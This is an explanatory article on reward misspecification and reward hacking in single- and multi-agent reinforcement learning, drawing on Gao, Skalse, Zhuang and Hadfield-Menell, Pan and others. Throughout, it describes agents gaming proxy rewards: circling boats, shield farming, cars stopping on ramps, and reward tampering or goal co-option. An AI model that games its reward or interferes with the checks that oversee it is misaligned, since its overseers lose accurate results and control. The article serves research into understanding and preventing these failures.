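# Overfitting to a misspecified reward in multi-agent learning

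## What it means to overfit to a reward when several agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated road, receives a number after each action, and gradually favours the actions that bring higher numbers. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the multi-agent branch of the field as finding the best decision rules for two or more agents that act in one environment. Applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning include warehouse robots, autonomous driving and automated trading.

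A reward usually leaves out part of what the designers want. An agent that trains on it for long enough can overfit, becoming very good at raising the reward and bad at the intended task. This happens to agents that learn alone, and other learners in the environment add more ways for it to happen.

### Reward, return and the need for proxies

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the total reward over a run of the task, averaged over chance outcomes. Most work discounts later rewards, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) do in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … Anything that leaves this sum unchanged has no influence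 on what the agent learns. A delivery robot rewarded only for the number of parcels it delivers will not learn to avoid scratching doors unless the scratches slow it down.

The designer's goal is what the people who built the system want from it, whether or not they have written it down. In training they nearly always use a proxy reward instead. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising machine behaviour, give two reasons. Some goals are hard to specify precisely, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation. Others are easy to recognise but so rare that an agent never reaches them by chance. Winning NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is an example of the second kind. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. An untrained agent's random moves practically never achieve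 that, so a reward for winning alone gives it nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore tend to train on the game score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

A reward based on human judgement can also be misspecified. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched video clips of a simulated claw and chose the clips in which it came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the judges. The reward was a proxy because it measured how a grasp looked from one angle. The researchers fixed the problem in this case by adding visual cues for depth.

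### The boat and the brick

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a misspecified reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing and used it as the reward. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

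Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably would not have circled forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon, so a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value Φ to every state and gives the agent a reward of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) for each move. With γ equal to 1, a boat that returns to its starting state gains nothing from this kind of shaping, however many laps it makes, whereas targets that reappear give it more reward on every lap.

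The brick-stacking task also involved reward shaping. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, because random movements hardly ever produce a stack. The team added intermediate rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they took as proof that the arm had grasped it. In one version, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face, and the arm flipped the brick over, which put that face on top. Popov and colleagues also found that one arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible,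 and another did not stack the bricks because letting go ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

The algorithm could learn the task. With better training set-ups, the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. One of those set-ups used no intermediate rewards. The team started practice runs at points along a successful solution, which made a reward for the finished stack sufficient. When a proxy is needed only because success is rare, making success more common during practice can remove that need, but this doesn't help when nobody knows how to write down the goal.

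A misspecified reward is a proxy reward that, when maximised, does not achieve the designer's goal. It is incomplete when it leaves out something valued, as the boat's score left out finishing the race. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring high on the proxy in a way that fails the goal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) ties "reward hacking" to training and uses "specification gaming" for the behaviour of finished models, but most authors treat the two as the same. Under one formal definition, cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward.

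The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among people who play CoastRunners, score correlates with racing because they are trying to race. Once an agent optimises the score itself, nothing maintains that correlation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes at least four mechanisms by which this can happen and relates the size of the effect to the amount of optimisation power applied to the proxy. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about learning algorithms. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle for something close to the intended behaviour, while a very good one finds the loophole, so improving the algorithm can make the outcome worse.

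### How far the comparison with overfitting holds

The word "overfitting" comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the names of the animals in them. The program overfits when it learns accidental features of its particular sample, so that its error on the training photographs keeps falling while its error on new photographs rises. Overfitting to a reward looks similar, in that further training raises the proxy reward but serves the designer's goal no better, or worse.

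The two failures have different causes and remedies, though. In the photograph case, the measure is right but the sample is too small or unrepresentative, so more photographs from the same source narrow the gap. The boat was trained on the wrong measure, and more races would only have reinforced its circling. Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard in supervised learning, would have missed the fault, because the agent would have scored very well on fresh CoastRunners races judged by the same points. A held-out evaluation has to differ from training in a way that matters, and to expose a wrong measure it has to use a different one.

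Goal misgeneralisation is a separate fault, in which the reward was right but the agent learned a different aim that happened to match it during training. For example, agents in a platform game were trained to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end of the level.

### When several agents learn at once

When several agents learn, the designers must decide whether to give each agent an individual reward for its own result or give every agent the same team reward for the group's result. A team reward makes learning harder, though it looks safer when the designers care about the group, because an agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions contributed to a shared success. Albrecht and colleagues list this problem, called multi-agent credit assignment, among the main challenges of the field.

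The target of learning changes as well. A single agent in a fixed environment has a best policy, but when there are several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and they are changing too. The usual reference point is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. There may be many equilibria. For example, no driver gains by switching sides if everyone drives on the left, and the same is true if everyone drives on the right. An equilibrium may also be bad for every agent.

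Many systems use self-play, in which an agent trains with or against copies of itself. This takes few resources and supplies an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner, but the agent never encounters others that behave differently from itself.

### Three omissions and the tests that expose them

A training objective for several agents can omit something the designer values, just as the boat's score did. This happened with a team reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit in an army is a separate learning agent, and the goal is to defeat the enemy army quickly. The designers rewarded the team for damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points, but one of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained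 units held off from finishing such enemies, let the shields recover, and then shot them down again in a cycle. The reward did not distinguish damage from victory, so this happened even though the agents' interests agreed completely and none was exploiting its teammates.

Measuring the goal itself, in this example the number of battles won and the time each took, exposes this omission. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task measures separately from the training reward for this reason. The advice is simple to follow when the goal is easy to count. It is harder when the reward was a proxy because nobody could define the goal, since evaluators then have to use a second proxy and hope that it fails in different cases from the first.

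Rewards that compare agents need particular care. PAIRED, a training method from 2020, uses one agent to design practice environments for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designing agent earns the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which should favour environments that are hard for the protagonist but possible to master. When the researchers tried the method on simulated robot control, the designing agent altered the resistance of a joint during each run and appeared to tell the two agents apart. It made the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist, so the score gap grew and the protagonist learned little. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers never established how the designing agent recognised which agent it was working with. The objective relied on the designing agent treating the two fairly but did not require it to.

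An objective can also leave out the effect of one agent's gain on the others. Each agent's reward may accurately record what that agent gets, and the problem appears only when the rewards are added together. In a standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator receives 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round, with a total of 2 where 6 was available. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, since players can punish defection later, yet agents that learned independently still defected continuously in the experiments that Dharna and colleagues describe. The way these agents learned kept them from the better outcome, because agents that took account of how their actions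 would alter the other's learning arrived at tit-for-tat in the same game, cooperating first and defecting only after a betrayal.

Detecting this kind of failure requires comparing the outcome with the best joint outcome, which in the dilemma means comparing 2 with 6. Each agent's learning curve will not reveal the failure, because every agent may be doing as well as it can given the others. In a large simulation nobody can compute the best joint outcome, so the comparison may have to use the result of a team trained on a shared reward, which is only a lower bound on what was possible. The comparison also requires deciding what "best" means. Albrecht and colleagues treat the sum of returns and the fairness of their distribution as separate criteria, and the two can rank outcomes differently.

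The remaining omission is the partners and opponents the agent will meet after training. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in several separate runs of the same algorithm, then swapped partners between runs and compared the rewards of the original and mixed pairs. On one map of a laser-tag game, the mixed pairs earned 34.2 per cent less, an effect they named joint-policy correlation. The loss almost disappeared in games that required little coordination. The agents had learned to play with or against one particular agent, and the training reward did not reveal this because that agent was always present.

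Testing an agent with agents from separate training runs is called cross-play, and the test collection Melting Pot applies a related idea across many games. Of the three omissions, this one is closest to ordinary overfitting, because the sample of companions was too narrow. Training with a wider range of companions can help, much as more photographs help an image classifier, but it does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. If two StarCraft teams had both learned to farm shields, they could probably swap members and keep collecting damage points, and a cross-play test scored by those points would not reveal the problem.

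### Specialists and the division of labour

A policy is a specialist in the stated objective if it does well on the training objective but badly on the designer's goal or outside its training conditions. The circling boat is one example, and a laser-tag player that plays much worse with a new partner is another. The field also uses "specialist" in a harmless sense, for an agent that takes on one part of a team's work.

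In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied that second sense in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two agents deliver soups for a shared reward. In a specialist team, one cook fills the pot while the other fetches bowls and serves. In a generalist team, both cooks make whole soups. Which arrangement is faster depends on the bottlenecks. If half of the work has to pass through a single pot and the other half can be done in parallel, their formula predicts that a second generalist speeds up the kitchen by a factor of 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33, compared with 2 in a kitchen without bottlenecks. Specializing helps more when the bottleneck is narrower, so a cook who only fills the pot may be serving the designer's goal as well as any cook could.

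Division of labour can still go wrong. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that in larger kitchens, agents tended to settle into separate roles even where two generalists would in theory have been faster. The reward was correctly specified, but the agents failed to maximise it. This differs from overfitting to a misspecified reward, where more successful training moves agents further from the intended goal.

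## A small model of an incomplete reward

Suppose a designer values two things, x and y, and their combined value is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Both come from the same supply of 10 units, so x + y = 10. The reward counts only x, so an agent that starts with x = 1 and y = 9 can raise its reward only by moving units from y to x.

| x | y | Reward | Value to the designer |
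|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The incomplete reward works well for the first four units, where reward and value rise together. A designer who stopped checking at x = 5 would have no reason to doubt it. After that, the reward keeps rising while the value falls. By x = 9 the whole gain is gone, and the last unit alone lowers the value by 0.84, more than the 0.47 gained over the first four units.

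The result depends on the shared supply and on the diminishing value of each good. If x and y had separate supplies, raising x would not reduce y, and omitting y from the reward would do no damage, though the agent would still have no reason to raise y. If the value were x + y, it would stay at 10 whatever the agent did.

### What happens to the goods a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the designer wants more of each of L attributes, but the proxy reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, which the model represents as a constraint. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy reward as high as the constraint allows.

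The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the state could not have been final.

Whether that is a disaster depends on where the floor is. In the x and y example the floor is zero and the value never drops below 3.16. The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no such limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) Then, for any choice of rewarded attributes and any level of utility, optimisation ends at or below that level if the floor of an omitted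 attribute is low enough. A household's savings are closer to this case than a stock of goods that runs out, because savings can turn into ever larger debts.

The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, the resources needed to add a unit of an attribute never fall towards zero, and the extra utility per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this last ratio the attribute's sensitivity.

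Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and her utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If the reward is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

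In a real case, the first assumption to check is that the rewarded and omitted goods compete for a shared resource. In the boat race that resource was time, since a boat circling the lagoon was not getting closer to the finish. The theorem does not apply where improving the rewarded good also improves the omitted one. The theorem also describes only the end of optimisation, so it does not predict how soon the turning point will come.

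### Limiting impact and changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to forbid the agent from changing anything the reward leaves out. If the omitted attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the rest correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the designer. In the x and y example, however, no units are left over, so fixing y at 9 also fixes x at 1, and the agent can do neither harm nor good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that even with spare resources, it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

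Their other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each step the designer rewards the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, the ones she currently cares about most. At x = 1 and y = 9, an extra unit of x is worth about three times as much as an extra unit of y, so she should reward x alone until x = 5. At that point an extra unit of either is worth the same, and she should halt the agent.

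This method's guarantee holds only if the agent does not waste resources, changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer checks it, and does not interfere with those checks. The first condition is needed because an agent that destroys a lot of y for a little x can do harm before anyone reacts. Without this condition, the best worst-case policy is to switch the agent off at once. Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the designer rewards the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and the agent holds the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state, provided the utility and constraint functions are suitably smooth and curved. All of this assumes that the designer can tell how much each attribute currently matters, including attributes she could not write into a complete reward.

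### When a pair of rewards is hackable

The resource model covers one way for a proxy to go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

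J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Some policy changes, such as moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0), improve the proxy but make the true result worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. No choice of rooms scores higher on that reward than another choice while cleaning fewer rooms in total.

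The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 rooms cleaned. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but cleans one room, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that may choose its actions at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The intuition is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation. The weights are how often the policy is expected to take that action in that situation, with later visits discounted. Each reward therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space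 of visit frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, and randomised policies can be adjusted finely enough to take that step.

A finite set of policies has gaps, and the harmful step may fall into one. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is at least one useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, but the designer may not have chosen that proxy. Excluding policies that score badly on the proxy, or that act very randomly, isn't enough to prevent hacking either, because the remaining sets still leave room for small steps.

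Under this strict definition, a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though no agent is likely to find that policy in training. Hackability means that a bad step exists, but whether an agent takes that step in training is an empirical question.

### Measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provided an early measurement of the rise and fall. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimised against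 a proxy while tracking the gold score.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy's favourite is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score relative to the original policy's score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. α sets how strongly the gold score rises with distance, and β sets how strongly that gain erodes. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5.

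Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit values up to 60,000, which they had not used to choose it. They link α to noise in the proxy, which wastes part of the selection effort. Simple, well-behaved noise would slow the rise but could not cause the fall. They attribute β mostly to the proxy failing on answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

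These curves describe one policy optimised against one fixed reward model, and the gold model is itself a proxy for people. The reinforcement learning formula also cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from human comparisons without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted how often GPT-4 favoured these methods' answers, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

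Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data reduced the problem, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). While K is the smaller term, the gain grows as √K, which is Gao and colleagues' d, so the formula still predicts the early rise. Once K passes roughly log M, the data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because the limit set by the data depends on log M, adding comparisons raises it slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

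They tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores without label noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent with it. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M less well. The two fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, though tests on the larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured √log M. The study still used a model in place of people, and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

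Some recent theory is more pessimistic. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in which an agent optimising over a large enough space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. They also cite Karwowski and colleagues' (2024) geometric explanation of the turning point, which fits well with Skalse and colleagues' account. Proxy and true reward can improve together until the policy reaches the edge of what is possible. After that, the only way to gain more proxy reward may be to move along that edge in a direction that lowers the true reward.

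### Treating the reward as evidence

The remedies so far restrain an agent that takes its reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent instead treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal. It assumes the designer wrote the reward with particular situations in mind.

Suppose the designer in the x and y example tested her reward only where y could not change. A reward for x and a reward for x plus y would then have produced the same behaviour, so we can't tell from her choice of the simpler one whether she cares about y. An agent that knows this has reason to be cautious when it first encounters a situation where y can fall.

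The method formalizes this reasoning with Bayes's rule. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward. The probability rises exponentially with the quality of that behaviour, at a rate set by a constant that represents how competent the agent takes her to be. The agent uses the proxy to infer a probability for each possible true reward, then draws a sample of these rewards and plans for the worst of them.

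Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The designer's reward favoured the target, then dirt, then grass, and left out lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test maps. A robot that followed the reward as written often drove through lava. Robots using inverse reward design did so less often, even when they had no label for lava and had to work from raw sensor readings. They also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings for lava, by heading for targets that both sensors identified. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrains, since it could misclassify lava as a target.

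A robot that avoids whatever its designer did not consider will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method required simple rewards, each a weighted sum of features, and it had to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. It also assumes that the proxy worked reasonably well in the environment the designer intended it for. The boat-racing score violates this assumption because it produced the circling in the game the researchers had chosen it for.

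Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that the designer may be wrong about the environment as well as the reward. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer has the two confused. Any reward that looks right to her will send the robot to the unsafe state, so there is no single "true reward" to infer. Their method instead infers which states she expects the robot to reach or avoid, and asks her when it is unsure.

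In grid-world tests, a modified version of inverse reward design violated about one to six of the person's expectations on average, depending on the task. This is weak evidence against the full method, because the modified version left out the original's probabilistic inference. The alternative violated none, but it was given the person's beliefs about the environment in advance, and a program with the correct answers answered its questions.

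### Several optimisers at once

Agents can settle in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them, as in the prisoner's dilemma, even if their rewards leave nothing out. A two-agent version of the first example separates this loss from the damage done by omitting something from the reward. Each agent i has 5 units and divides them between its own output, xᵢ, and a shared good, y, such as the upkeep of a machine that both use. The designer's value is √x₁ + √x₂ + √y. She gives each agent a reward of √xᵢ + ½√y, so the two rewards add up to her value.

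The best outcome gives each of the three goods 3.33 units, for a value of 5.48. It is not an equilibrium, because an agent that moves a little from upkeep to its own output keeps the whole gain and bears only half the loss. In the only equilibrium, each output is 4.44 and upkeep is 1.11. The value there is 5.27, and both agents earn less than at the best outcome. If the rewards leave out upkeep, each agent puts everything into its own output and the value falls to 4.47. Including upkeep in the rewards therefore recovers most of the loss here, and the rest comes from how the designer divided the rewards between the agents. Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower, is a well-known example of the same gap between equilibrium and best outcome.

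Giving both agents the full value as a team reward would close the gap here, because neither could then gain from a change that lowered the total. In more complex settings, a shared goal may not be enough. Manheim (2018) points out in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that agents with the same goal can still be stuck in a stable bad equilibrium, because leaving it takes a coordinated move.

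Manheim sorts the failures that arise between optimising agents into five types. He supports them with toy models and examples from human and automated systems, so the list shows which failures can happen but not how often.

The first type, accidental steering, is the one with a clear single-agent counterpart. Several agents together push a system into a region where their measures no longer track their goals. In one of Manheim's models, each agent raises its own variable, which helps everyone until the total crosses a threshold and then harms everyone. With a threshold of 10, three agents at 3 each are safe, but one more unit from each takes the total to 12. The damage looks like ordinary overoptimisation, but no agent caused it alone or could have predicted it from its own variable. Fishing fleets in separate regions can destroy a fish population this way. Manheim also cites two simple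 pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

The other four types need a second agent by definition:

- **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Research groups that compete for a fixed pool of grants, for example, spend effort on applications that could have gone into research.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** one agent exploits the flaws in another's model of the world. A game-playing program may learn which openings its opponent handles worst.
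- **Input spoofing and filtering:** one agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake product reviews do this to a rating system.
- **Goal co-option:** one agent gains control of the system that another runs on or relies on, and alters its reward, data or outputs.

Goal co-option closely resembles reward tampering, in which a single agent corrupts the process that produces its own reward. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a kind of reward hacking. In goal co-option, as Manheim describes it, the agent whose reward changes is the victim.

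Remedies designed for a single agent only partly work when there are several. Manheim considers quantilisers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring share of their options instead of always taking the top one. Quantilising may reduce accidental overoptimisation and make an agent less likely to exploit others, but it does not protect the agent from being exploited or prevent failures caused by interaction between agents. Impact limits set separately for each agent have a similar weakness. In the threshold example, a limit of 4 units each would have allowed all three agents to take the step that did the damage.

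## Simulated traffic: cars rewarded for average speed

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded self-driving cars on a simulated highway for average speed, which looks like a sensible measure of traffic flow. The goal was short commutes with little acceleration. Small neural networks trained on this reward learned to merge from the ramp while slowing the other cars only slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

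The road is a straight highway joined by an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. These cars do not learn. A single policy controls the remaining cars, setting each one's acceleration based on its position and speed and those of the cars directly ahead and behind.

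There is therefore only one learner among the simulated drivers, so the difficulties of several agents adapting to each other do not arise. The other drivers still matter because they react predictably to the learner and their speeds count towards its reward.

### Why a stopped car raises the average speed

When a car joins the highway, the driver behind it slows down to restore the gap, and the drivers further back slow down in turn. Highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, so these small losses can add up to more than the merging car's own speed. The average speed can therefore be higher if the car stays stopped on the ramp.

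The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Nine highway cars and one ramp car each have 1,500 metres to travel. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If it waits for five minutes, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second, and the ramp car then covers the distance at the same speed on an empty road.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car waits 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
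| Average speed in the first minute | 20 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Commute of each highway car | 75 s | 60 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 75 s | 360 s |
| Average commute | 75 s | 90 s |

Stopping the ramp car lowers the average speed by 2 metres per second, and the faster highway cars raise it by 4.5. The stop would raise the average as long as each highway car sped up by more than about 2.2 metres per second. However long the ramp car waits, it lowers the average by no more than 2 metres per second, because its speed cannot fall below zero. But its commute time has no upper limit, and each extra minute of waiting adds six seconds to the average commute of the ten cars.

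A short wait would have improved both measures. In this example, the average commute is 60 seconds plus a tenth of the waiting time, so any wait under 150 seconds gives a shorter average commute than merging at once. But the speed reward gives the car no reason to stop waiting while traffic keeps coming, because merging always slows somebody down. The other half of the goal, low acceleration, doesn't discourage waiting either, because a stationary car does not accelerate and the cars passing it have less need to brake.

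### Nine proxies and three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four environments: simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, simulated blood glucose in a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. They sorted the errors in the proxies into three kinds.

A misweighted proxy includes the same concerns as the goal but gives them the wrong relative importance. If a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses acceleration as a proxy for emissions, a reward that penalizes acceleration too little is misweighted. An ontological error replaces one measure of a concept with another that behaves differently. Congestion could be measured by commute time or by speed, and the merge experiment replaced commute time with speed. A proxy with a scope error covers too small an area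 or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
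| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

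Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with ontological errors, and the one with a scope error. Nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is generally safer, and the categories overlap. For example, ignoring political cost could equally be called misweighting with a weight of zero.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In four of the five harmful cases, the proxy reward rose with network size, but at some threshold the behaviour changed and the true reward dropped sharply. They call these changes phase transitions. A designer who tested only smaller networks at the merge would have seen cars merging acceptably, with no sign that a larger network would make a car stop.

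Whether some of the outcomes count as harmful depends on whose goal is treated as the true one. In the epidemic simulator, where the policy can tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions, the larger network tightened them earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It counts as a failure because the true reward included political cost, on the assumption that the public would resent restrictions imposed before illness was visible.

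The glucose case is even more debatable. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment as a poorer patient might see it. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall.

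The harmless cases also help explain the harmful ones. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks shot less but flew better and collected points by passing checkpoints. Surviving raised both rewards, so using the wrong one did little damage. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

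### Other kinds of capability

Pan and colleagues also tried three ways other than network size to make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that puts too little weight on smooth movement. Proxy and true reward both rose at first, but further training lowered the true reward. The table lists this proxy as harmless when network size increases, so testing network size alone can miss harm caused by longer training.

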